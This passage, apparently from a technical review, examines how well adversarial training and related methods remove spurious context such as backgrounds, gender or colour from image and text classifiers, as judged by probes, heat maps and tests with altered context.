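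Information about the writer's race remained even in the features of tweets used for adversarial training, so overfitting alone does not explain why probes could recover it. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where they still reached 58.1 to 64.3% accuracy. Rare words may be part of the reason, because the network has few chances to adjust its response to them. Tweets for which the probes consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed. Unusual scenery could remain in an image classifier's features for the same reason.

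Making the adversary stronger helped only partly. Elazar and Goldberg tried wider branches, larger values of λ, and several branches with separate random starting weights. Five branches lowered the leakage of race from the sentiment network to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best for every combination of label and concept.

They also skewed the data so that most tweets with a given sentiment came from one group, which is closer to the situation with whales and the sea. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced data, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising sentiment. Leakage was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. A more powerful branch is not necessarily a more effective adversary, since wider branches raised leakage to between 64 and 69%. Using five branches lowered it only to 58.6%.

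### Gender in photographs of objects and actions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one behind CLAD, applied the test to images in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained ResNet-50 networks to name the objects in COCO photographs and the actions in imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled by what people are doing. The protected concept was the gender of the person in the picture. Their probes predicted gender from the networks' raw output scores, one for each object or action. They trained and tested the probes on equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy was 50%.

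Correct labels can reveal gender too. In COCO, for instance, photographs with plates show women more often than men. Wang and colleagues therefore defined dataset leakage as a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from the correct labels alone, and model leakage as its accuracy at predicting gender from the network's scores.

Subtracting one from the other would not be a fair comparison, because the network makes mistakes and mistakes blur whatever the labels reveal. So they randomly flipped correct labels until these were as inaccurate as the network's predictions. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines missed labels and false ones into a score from 0 to 100. If λ_M is model leakage and λ_D(*a*) is dataset leakage after the labels have been degraded to accuracy *a*, bias amplification is

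$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a).$$

The 83.6% in the whale example is the same kind of adjusted figure. If a probe predicted the background from that classifier's outputs 88% of the time, amplification would be 4.4 percentage points.

In COCO, gender could be predicted from the correct labels 67.7% of the time, and 60.5% after flipping. It could be predicted from the network's scores 70.5% of the time, an amplification of 9.9 points over the flipped labels. In imSitu, the figures were 56.5% for the flipped labels and 76.9% for the scores, an amplification of 20.5 points.

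Balancing the data hardly changed this. Wang and colleagues discarded COCO images until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women, which reduced the training set from 22,826 images to 6,156. Dataset leakage fell from 67.7% to 53.2%, but the network trained on the balanced images still leaked 63.2%. Amplification rose slightly, to 10.4 points. They attribute this to unlabelled content in the images, because a dataset can be balanced only for things that have labels. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, a network may use them to recognise cooking, and children appear with women more often than with men.

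Some of the measured amplification may come from the design of the comparison. The probe for model leakage gets graded scores, while the one for dataset leakage gets only yes-or-no labels. A network might score "handbag" at 2 in one photograph and 5 in another, and the difference could help predict gender even if both count as "yes". Randomly flipping labels is also a crude imitation of real mistakes, which tend to involve small or hidden objects. Comparisons between networks are more reliable because the probes all get the same kind of score.

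### Where to remove gender from an image classifier

Wang and colleagues tried an adversarial branch at the last convolutional block, at the block before it, and on the image itself. In the image version, another network masked parts of the photograph before the classifier received it. The training loss rewarded masks that kept the rest of the picture intact while making gender hard to predict.

They compared these methods with simply blurring people or blacking them out. The table gives model leakage in per cent, amplification in percentage points and F1:

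| Method | COCO leakage | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu leakage | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.5 | 9.3 | 51.8 | 75.7 | 19.8 | 37.3 |
| People blurred | 68.2 | 8.2 | 50.3 | – | – | – |
| People blacked out along their outline | 65.7 | 6.0 | 48.7 | – | – | – |
| People blacked out with a box | 64.0 | 5.3 | 41.8 | 63.1 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
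| Adversary on the image | 68.5 | 8.0 | 52.8 | 71.3 | 15.5 | 36.9 |
| Adversary at the second-last block | 66.7 | 6.5 | 51.1 | 72.4 | 16.2 | 38.4 |
| Adversary at the last block | 64.9 | 4.6 | 52.5 | 62.7 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Balanced data | 63.2 | 10.4 | 42.9 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| Balanced data, adversary at the last block | 54.9 | 2.5 | 39.0 | 57.5 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

The adversary worked best at the last block, where it cut amplification by 53% on COCO and 67% on imSitu and lowered F1 by about 1.2 and 2.3 points. But it removed less of the gender information than these percentages suggest. Gender could still be predicted correctly from the COCO scores 64.9% of the time, so almost three quarters of the above-chance leakage remained. On imSitu, a little under half remained.

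Much of the gender information comes from a photograph's surroundings, since leakage from the COCO network was still 64.0% when a black box covered every person. The boxes also hid objects that people were holding or standing near, and F1 fell by 12 points. The adversary achieved nearly the same leakage while lowering F1 by about a tenth as much.

Unlike Jia and colleagues, Wang and colleagues controlled for general damage to the network's features. They did this by adding random noise, which lowers leakage as well as accuracy because it destroys information of every kind. Of the methods they tried, only adversarial training consistently gave a better trade-off between accuracy and amplification than noise did. This is good evidence that the branch removed gender more selectively than noise did. The loss of accuracy also looks modest in newer classifiers. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck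 Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) reports that adversarial removal of gender lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3% in three classifiers built on CLIP.

The comparison between layers is less clear. The branches had different designs, so a better result at the last block may partly reflect a better branch. The last block is also closest to the scores that the probes take as input. People can look at the masks directly, which is an advantage. The masks sometimes hide only a face or some clothing and sometimes a whole person, and they tend to leave objects such as benches and frisbees visible. But on COCO the masked images led to more leakage than the other two adversarial versions.

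Jia and colleagues define an agnostic model by its features, and none of these figures tests that definition. The model outputs one score per object or action, but its last block produces many thousands of numbers. A concept could be easy to predict from those numbers even if it is hard to predict from the scores.

### Several concepts in one face classifier

Alvi and colleagues report results for the features themselves, after trying to remove three concepts at once from each of four face classifiers. The best result was in the age classifier, where the accuracy of predicting ancestral origin from the features fell from 83% to 25%, which is exactly chance. That classifier's accuracy on age also fell, from 79% to 74%. The classifiers for gender and head direction lost no accuracy, and the one for ancestral origin gained a point.

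Alvi and colleagues don't describe a separate probe, though. Their figures appear to come from the branches used in training, and scores of this kind were misleading in the experiments on tweets. Their branches do have a better chance of detecting the concept than those in an ordinary DANN, because the procedure trains them until they stop improving before each change to the features. But each branch appears to have only one layer, so it would miss a concept that the features encode in a more complicated way.

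They also plotted the age classifier's features in two dimensions, using a method that places similar images close together. Men and women formed separate clusters after ordinary training and overlapped after training to remove gender. This is encouraging, but reducing 4,096 features to two dimensions discards so much information that a probe could still predict gender from the full features even if the plot shows no separation.

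### Recent audits of medical images

Hospitals use different scanners and settings, so a network can often identify where an X-ray was taken. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, complain that many papers claim to have removed such differences without measuring them. They trained a network on unlabelled chest X-rays from two American collections, with and without a gradient reversal branch for the source. A linear probe then identified the source of 98.9% of images without the branch and 85.0% with it, compared with 50% by chance.

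Different rates of pneumonia in the two collections don't explain the remaining 85.0% accuracy. About 0.9% of training images in one collection and 2.4% in the other had a pneumonia label. With equal numbers of images from each, knowing this label would raise the best possible accuracy at identifying the collection only from 50% to about 50.8%. Bouaziz and Chebouba gave the adversary a weight of 0.2, partly to preserve performance on pneumonia, and a stronger adversary might have removed more information about the hospital. They conclude that their results support the claim that leakage was reduced, but not that the features are independent of the hospital.

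*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found a similar gap in models that estimate age. The branch's predictions became less correlated with the protected attributes during training, but a new logistic probe could still recover considerable information about them. The probe's accuracy usually fell as the adversary's weight increased.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried five kinds of probe and reported the best result. When classifiers were trained in the ordinary way on two chest X-ray tasks, the best probe predicted the patient's sex from their features with an AUROC of 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. After removal, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.64. The removal used normalizing flows, which reshape the distribution of the features directly, rather than an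 adversarial branch. None of the methods they tested removed the information completely. They suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits from removal because it was incomplete, but they have not tested this explanation directly.

Their results also show why a single overall probe can mislead. On Dutch census data, where they had made the label more common in one group than the other, removal lowered the best probe's score from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance. But among people with the same label, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.79. A theorem by He and colleagues predicts this kind of dependence. Anyone who ran only the overall probe would have concluded that removal had succeeded. For whales and jaguars, researchers would need to probe for the background separately within each species.

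### What a probe can miss, and what it cannot establish

A probe gives a lower bound on leakage, because a better probe might detect more. Wang and colleagues found that deeper probes raised the bound only slightly. A one-layer probe measured 68.8% on the original COCO network, and deeper ones trained on the same data measured 70.5 to 71.0%. The difference can be much larger after a method has removed the information that simple probes use. *FairSplit* (2026) divides a model's features into one part meant to hold a sensitive attribute and another meant to be free of it. On features from CLIP, a linear probe scored only 50 to 64% on the second part, but a nonlinear probe recovered the attribute in every setting. Bouaziz and Chebouba used only a linear probe, so their 85.0% may be an underestimate.

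Parikh and colleagues point out that whether a probe can recover a concept depends on both the dataset and the model. For Jia and colleagues' network, someone would therefore have to label the backgrounds of the animal photographs and train probes on those photographs, not only on empty scenes.

High leakage can be misleading too, because a probe may rely on features of the label, as Kumar and colleagues warn, or find a concept that the classifier doesn't use. In Bouaziz and Chebouba's study, features from a network trained only on ImageNet identified the source of an X-ray almost perfectly. The network can't have learned to rely on differences between hospitals, since it was never trained on X-rays, but its features preserve much of what is in an image.

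*Association Restoration Test* (2026) reports that some methods designed to make classifiers unlearn a spurious correlation improved worst-group accuracy, yet probes could still recover the unwanted attribute about as well as after ordinary training. The final layer may have stopped using the attribute even though the features still contained it. If so, the improvement may not last, because developers often retrain the final layer when they adapt a network to a new task, and the new layer could use the attribute again.

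## What heat maps can show about a model's reasons

A probe can detect the sea in a network's features even if the label predictor ignores it. Researchers often use heat maps to find out which parts of an image a prediction depends on. The common kinds of heat map measure different things, and one of them doesn't involve the prediction.

### How the maps work

The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a coarse grid. In Jia and colleagues' network, the grid probably has seven by seven cells, with 512 filter responses in each. The simplest heat map shows the strongest response in each cell, enlarged to the size of the photograph. Jia and colleagues describe their whale and jaguar maps this way, so the maps don't show how the label predictor used the features.

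Class activation mapping (CAM) brings in the label predictor. It requires a network that averages each filter's responses over the grid and then computes the score for a label as a weighted sum of those averages. If *A_ij^k* is the response of filter *k* in cell (*i*, *j*) and *w_k* is the filter's weight for "killer whale", the map is

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A_{ij}^k.$$

The average of this map over all cells equals the whale score, apart from a constant, so the map divides the score among the regions of the image.

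Jia and colleagues' label predictor has four layers, so it has no single weight per filter. Grad-CAM, a more general version of class activation mapping, instead calculates each filter's weight by averaging the gradient of the label's score with respect to that filter's responses. It also sets negative values in the finished map to zero.

The two kinds of map can mark different parts of the same image. Suppose one filter responds to open sea with a strength of 5 and another responds to fins with a strength of 3. The strongest-response map marks the sea, even if the label predictor gives the water filter a weight of zero. Now suppose adversarial training shrinks the water response to 0.5, and the label predictor compensates by giving the water filter a weight of 10 and the fin filter a weight of zero. The strongest-response map now marks the whale, although the decision depends entirely on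 the water. A class activation map would still mark the sea. The whale maps at α = 0.8 therefore don't rule out that the classifier still relies on water.

Both kinds of map are also less precise than they look. If the pooling in Jia and colleagues' network follows VGG, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels on the map but is computed from a patch of 94 by 94 pixels, almost nine times the area.

Input gradients give a much finer map. For a score *S* and an image *x*, the map is

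$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This is a narrower question than whether the background matters. Making one pixel of sea a little brighter may do nothing even if replacing the whole sea with forest would change the answer. Several other methods modify the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients add it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharper pictures.

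### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps change when the network has learned something different or nothing at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map of its reasons should look different from one for a network trained on the true labels.

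Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same map however many layers had random weights. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still recognisable in the map after much of the network was random, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original ones.

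The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the pattern of nearby units that are switched on. This pattern stays the same across a smooth patch of sea but changes at the outline of a whale, so the outline appears in the map even if the network has learned nothing about whales.

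*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images. If a picture shows one object on a plain background, maps from a trained network and a random one may both mark that object because there is little else to mark. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then marked the right object and passed. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore not fail on another. Passing also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since the map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong region.

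### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The cues were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each linked to one class. To check that the trained networks used the cues, they counted a network as reliant on a cue if adding it switched more than 85% of the network's predictions of other classes to the linked class, and as normal if every cue switched less than 10%.

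They then compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the similarity on a scale where two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. All the images contained the tag, but only the reliant networks used it:

| Map | Hand X-rays, reliant network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
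| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but on the dog photographs they highlighted it about as clearly when the network did not. All the methods did poorly at revealing reliance on the blur, the planted cue most like a natural background.

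The study also examined maps for images without the tag, which are what a developer would usually be looking at when nobody suspects a cue. For three of the four methods, the maps of reliant and normal networks were only weakly similar. But a developer normally has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that this holds in general and argues that some explanation methods may detect cues that are unknown in advance.

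Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. With no explanations, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. The only group to reject the classifier had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user defines in advance. That group's median rating was 2. In the husky study, by contrast, nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing explanations, perhaps because snow is easy to name once it is highlighted in a picture.

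### More recent tests

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and absent from a third. Networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark, because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was no longer associated with dogs.

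The maps barely reflected this. Clark and colleagues measured how strongly five methods marked the watermarked area compared with the rest of the image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that measure, while the training set explained at most 3%. Even for networks trained on images without watermarks, the maps marked the watermark strongly, and the maps again resembled the output of an edge detector.

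These results have three qualifications. The five methods included neither plain gradients nor Grad-CAM, which had passed the earlier tests. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the map values, although the effect of random weights on integrated gradients had been clearest in those signs. And responding to a watermark that is unrelated to the label may help a network classify the image, for instance by letting it subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. Even so, a developer who sees a bright watermark in a map can't tell whether the network is using it as evidence for the label or correcting for it.

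A heat map can mislead when the decision depends on something missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch added to the training images, and often classified sheep without the patch as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The network had made the mistake because the patch was absent, which a heat map of the test image cannot show.

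In the two-animal experiment, a network that classifies an image as "killer whale" whenever it detects no foliage could still produce a heat map centred on the whale.

A cue in a fixed position may be easier to detect. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on cats and cars with a small white square in the top-left corner of every car image. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the heat map fell on the square 96% of the time for input gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner 56% and 92% of the time. Nothing conspicuous was in the corner of those images, so edges can't explain the peaks. But backgrounds have no fixed position and usually fill most of the frame.

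Jia and colleagues' comparison avoids one of these problems because they made both maps from the same photograph. A conspicuous edge would affect both maps, so a shift in highlighting from sea to whale must come from a difference between the networks, though not necessarily from the concept branch.

### A stronger protocol

According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), most analyses of heat maps are qualitative and examine one image at a time. A better test would start with heat maps for every test photograph, from several training runs of both the DANN and an otherwise identical network with no concept branch. The maps should be computed from the label predictor's score, for example with Grad-CAM.

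The next step is to outline the object in each photograph, which used to take a lot of manual work. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) uses an automatic tool and compares its outlines with existing ones for 12,419 ImageNet photographs. The average overlap was 0.93, where overlap is the area both outlines cover divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

If *M_i* is the non-negative map value at pixel *i*, the share of the map on the object is

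$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} M_i}{\sum_i M_i}.$$

This number is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the object. If a whale fills 20% of the picture, a uniform map would place 20% of its total on the whale. A map that places 50% there is 2.5 times as concentrated on the whale as a uniform map. Researchers can then subtract the ordinary network's share from the DANN's for each photograph and report the average difference with its uncertainty.

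An average may still hide a cue that matters in only a few pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments and tabulates each segment's mean map value across images. Such a table could show, for example, that a network had stopped responding to water but still responded to boats.

Even a large rise in the share only describes the maps, so the last step is to change the background and record the effect on the prediction. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) takes a similar approach, masking parts of the input to check the regions it identifies. But any edit can disturb a network, so the test needs a control edit.

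*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) provides a good model. It used 23,176 composite images of birds and kept the bird, its position and its size fixed. Some edits replaced a land background with water or the reverse, and control edits replaced a background with another of the same type. The paper measured the change in the margin, the lead of the originally predicted class over the other, and computed

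$$\rho = \frac{\text{average size of change, different type}}{\text{average size of change, same type}}.$$

If ρ is 1, switching between land and water matters no more than any other change of scene. For three image encoders trained with captions, ρ was 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39. According to the paper, differences between individual scenes and traces of the editing limit how much of this effect can be attributed to the type of background.

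For a DANN that has removed the scene, ρ should be close to 1 and clearly lower than for the ordinary network. Researchers should also report the numerator and denominator, since ρ would fall if the DANN became more sensitive to every edit. If the map share rose but the edits changed the predictions as much as before, the heat maps would have changed without a change in how the model decides.

Tests on the background alone need similar care. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) tests software that identifies individual jaguars by their coats. Blacking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole that reveals the animal's pose and the framing of the photograph. The paper therefore fills the hole with generated scenery, measures how well the software still identifies the jaguar, and divides that score by the software's score on the animal alone.

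### Training on the explanation

Instead of using maps to check a network, a developer can make the map part of the training objective. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this a year before Jia and colleagues' similarly named paper. Someone first marks the pixels that should not matter. In the formula below, *A_nd* is 1 if pixel *d* of image *n* is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ_nk* is the probability of label *k*. Training then minimises

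$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2,$$

plus a standard penalty on large weights. The added term is large when small changes to forbidden pixels would change the predicted probabilities.

A test of this penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. With it, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on plain digits.

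This is evidence about the network's behaviour as well as its heat maps, because a network that still used the random squares would have made errors. The task was easy in one respect, since the region to be ignored was small and its exact position was known.

The method can work with masks for only some of the images. On tiny artificial images that could be classified by either of two rules, masks for about 1,000 of them, or 5% of the data, were enough to make the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty masks were enough when every training batch included some of them.

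Ross and colleagues also tried a version without masks. They trained a network, trained another with the first network's largest-gradient pixels off limits, and repeated the process. On the digits, the second network already avoided using the squares, but some later networks used them again, so an expert would still have to choose among the networks.

A small gradient doesn't guarantee that the network ignores a pixel. Suppose a feature is 0 when a grey square is darker than a certain shade and 1 when it is lighter. The feature's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty barely affects it, but changing the square from dark to light could reverse the prediction. Ross and colleagues describe input gradients as first-order explanations, accurate only for small changes in the input.

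In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020) used photographs from COCO, which come with object outlines. In every fifth pass through the data, they made a Grad-CAM map for the correct label of each image. If the map's brightest point fell outside the object, they set the features outside the object's outline to zero for that training step. If it fell on the object, they kept the features wherever the map was above zero, including any on the background.

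Accuracy on new COCO photographs hardly changed, at 62.0% compared with 61.9% for ordinary training. On six other kinds of image, such as sketches and paintings, it rose by an average of 2.6% in relative terms, or a little over one percentage point. By an automatic measure, the maps improved on 1,321 of about 16,000 validation photographs. Crowd workers compared the old and new maps for only those photographs, so their judgments are weak evidence about the rest. They preferred the new map in 67% of cases and called a tie in another 17%. They were judging which map looked like a better explanation, and they could do that without knowing how either network reached its answer.

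Training on explanations requires outlines of the object or the forbidden region for at least some images, while a DANN instead requires labels for the concept to be removed, such as coast or forest. Outlines are little help when the unwanted cue also covers the object, as a colour tint from a particular camera does. Concept labels can include such a tint if someone knows to label it.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) measured how closely better heat maps correspond to better behaviour. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and linked each class to a coloured patch, a type of background or an overall tint. Methods that trained the heat map directly increased the share of it on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, averaged over the settings, but improved accuracy without the planted link by at most 1.6 points. Training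 on extra copies of the images with only the clothing visible raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although this worked less well for the tint.

Even these gains may be larger than a developer would get, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on images without the link, and a developer may not have such images. None of these three studies included a DANN trained on the same images, so they can't show which approach removes a background better.

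If a network was trained to produce heat maps that highlight the object, such a map is weak evidence that the network uses the object, because training may have changed the map more than the decision. Similarly, a DANN trains its feature extractor to make the concept branch fail, so the branch's failure is weak evidence that the features no longer encode the concept. DANN training doesn't use heat maps, so a change in them is more independent evidence. For a network trained on heat maps, a more independent test would be to change the background or probe the features for it.

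## Accuracy when the context is deliberately changed

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on context is to change the context and count the mistakes. Researchers plant a correlation in the training images, or choose a dataset that already has one, and then test the network on images without it. To interpret the score, they compare it with the scores of two other networks. The first is trained normally on the same images and shows how much harm the correlation does. The second is trained on images without the correlation and shows roughly how well a network could do. If these two get 70% and 90%, a method that gets 85% has closed three quarters of the gap.

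Such a test could have shown why accuracy fell in the jaguar and killer whale experiment. On images without the correlation between animal and background, a network that no longer uses the background should do better than an ordinarily trained one, and a network with damaged features should do worse.

### Digits, pets and faces

Kim and colleagues ran three tests of their method, which combines gradient reversal with a loss based on mutual information. In the first, each handwritten digit had its own typical colour in the training images, with some random variation, and a random colour in the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way classified the digits largely by colour. The typical colours of 1 and 3 were similar shades of blue-green, and the network made similar mistakes whether all the test digits were in one shade or the other. Their method removed this pattern. In most settings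 it was slightly more accurate than a network trained and tested on greyscale digits.

The second test used photographs of pets. One training set contained only bright dogs and dark cats, and the other only dark dogs and bright cats. Each network was then tested on the set it had not seen, where brightness pointed to the wrong animal every time. The table gives accuracy there in per cent:

| Training | Trained on bright dogs, dark cats | Trained on dark dogs, bright cats |
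|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0 | 66.5 |
| Ordinary, greyscale images | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gradient reversal alone | 83.6 | 78.1 |
| Confusion loss | 85.3 | 78.1 |
| Confusion loss and gradient reversal | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| Kim and colleagues' full method | 90.3 | 87.3 |

Gradient reversal alone, the method closest to a plain DANN, raised accuracy by about 9 and 12 points. General damage can't explain gains like these. The greyscale networks are a poor reference because a greyscale photograph still shows whether an animal is bright or dark. Kim and colleagues also report gains on 12,500 mixed photographs, from 92.5% to 96.4% with the first training set. But those photographs had no public labels, so accuracy was measured against the predictions of another network trained on all the original data.

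Adversarial training helped even though species and brightness always agreed in the training images, the situation in which the gradients cancelled in the two-cue example. The concept labels probably help explain this. Kim and colleagues reduced the resolution of each picture by a factor of four, sorted its colour values into eight levels, and trained the branch to predict those levels rather than "bright" or "dark". Two bright dogs on different lawns then have different labels, so the branch can learn about colour from differences within a class. The network had also learned to recognise many shapes from ImageNet before this training began.

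The third test used celebrity faces, with age or gender as the concept labels. One training set contained women under 30 and men of 40 or over. When tested on women of 40 or over and men under 30, networks with ordinary training recognised gender correctly 59.9% of the time, those trained with the confusion loss 63.7%, and those trained with the full method 68.0%. When the networks were trained on the second set and tested on the first, the figures were 57.8%, 57.3% and 64.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so even the best networks relied heavily on age.

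Kim and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller because age and gender are not independent in faces, whereas a digit's colour is unrelated to its shape. The concept labels may also have contributed, because a person's age determines their gender in these training sets, so a branch that predicts age also penalises the extractor for recognising gender.

### Colour and greyscale images in ten classes

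The most damaging result for adversarial removal comes from *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* by Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), a different team from those behind CLAD and the gender-leakage study. They built a dataset called CIFAR-10S from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They converted 95% of the training images to greyscale in five classes and 5% in the other five. The test set contained every test photograph in both colour and greyscale, so colour was unrelated to class.

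A network with ordinary training classified 89.0% of the colour images correctly. A network trained only on greyscale images got 93.0% on the same test, so the correlation had reduced accuracy more than the colour information had improved it. A network trained only on colour images reached 95.1%.

Wang and colleagues then compared several remedies on the same kind of network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In the table, accuracy is in per cent. The last column measures how unevenly the network spreads its predictions of each class between colour and greyscale images, from 0 for perfectly even to 0.5 when each class is predicted for only one kind of image:

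| Training | Colour images | Greyscale images | Mean | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 0.074 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 0.066 |
| Adversary with confusion loss | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 0.101 |
| Adversary with reversed loss and projection | 84.6 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 0.094 |
| Twenty combinations of class and colour, then rebalanced | 91.2 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 0.040 |
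| Separate class predictions for colour and greyscale | 92.4 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 0.004 |

Both adversarial methods were more than four points less accurate than a classifier trained with no remedy, and their predictions depended more on colour. The first method applies Alvi and colleagues' confusion loss to the features just before the final layer. The second reverses the adversary's loss and also removes the part of the label gradient that would help the adversary. Its adversary takes the network's class scores as input instead of its features, so neither method is exactly a DANN. But Wang and colleagues tried other combinations of layer and loss and got similar results.

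The best method uses the colour labels to train two output layers on shared features, one for colour images and one for greyscale. Unlike a DANN, it doesn't try to remove colour from the features. Each training image updates only the output layer for its own kind. At test time, the software adds the two layers' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Classes that are rare among colour images are common among greyscale ones, so the layers' biases towards the classes common in their own training images largely cancel out. Using only the output layer that matched the test image gave 88.9% accuracy, little better than ordinary training. Adding the scores closed 85% of the gap to the greyscale-trained network on colour images.

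### Why the adversary did so badly

The first of two reasons Wang and colleagues give is that other features can stand in for the protected one. If a loan applicant's employment history includes "nurse", a model can guess that the applicant is probably a woman, but employment history is also needed to judge the loan. Removing everything that helps predict gender therefore removes useful evidence too. In CIFAR-10S, an image's class is correlated with whether it is in colour, and plots of the features showed that adversarial training had blurred the boundaries between classes as well as the boundary between colour and greyscale.

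We can quantify this with the argument about whales at sea. Each mostly colour class makes up 19% of the colour images and 1% of the greyscale ones, and the mostly greyscale classes have the reverse proportions. If the features were independent of colour, the network would have to choose each class equally often for both kinds of image, and it could then label at most 55% of the training images correctly. The adversarial networks lost accuracy but still got about 84% on the test images, so their features can't have been close to independent of colour. In a separate check, a linear classifier could tell colour from greyscale images by their features 99.0% of the time before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing.

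The second reason is that networks represent colour even when the training data gives them no incentive to use it as a shortcut. A linear classifier could still distinguish colour from greyscale 82% of the time using the features of the network trained only on colour images. Wang and colleagues conclude that it makes sense that removing colour information harms classification. This is less convincing, because features can contain information that the classifier doesn't need. The greyscale-trained network reached 93.0% on colour images without having learned anything from colour, so good features for this task don't have to depend on it. The correlation between class and colour seems to explain the harm better than any need for colour itself.

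Some of the lost accuracy may come from the choice of optimiser rather than from removing context. Wang and colleagues trained the adversarial networks with Adam and most of the other networks with gradient descent with momentum, and they report no results for a network trained with Adam but without an adversary. Acuna and colleagues later found Adam to be the least stable of the usual optimisers for DANNs.

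The pattern held in two further datasets, though. When the two kinds of image were CIFAR-10 photographs and similar small ones from ImageNet, ordinary training got 79.4%, the two adversaries 74.1% and 73.1%, and separate predictions 83.5%. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to recognise 34 attributes, such as smiling, in celebrity faces. They measured average precision, which is how well a network ranks faces with an attribute above those without, and weighted men and women equally. Ordinary training scored 74.7, the confusion loss 71.9 and separate predictions 76.3. Repeating the rare combinations scored highest, at 77.6. These networks all used Adam, so the optimiser can't explain the adversary's lower score here.

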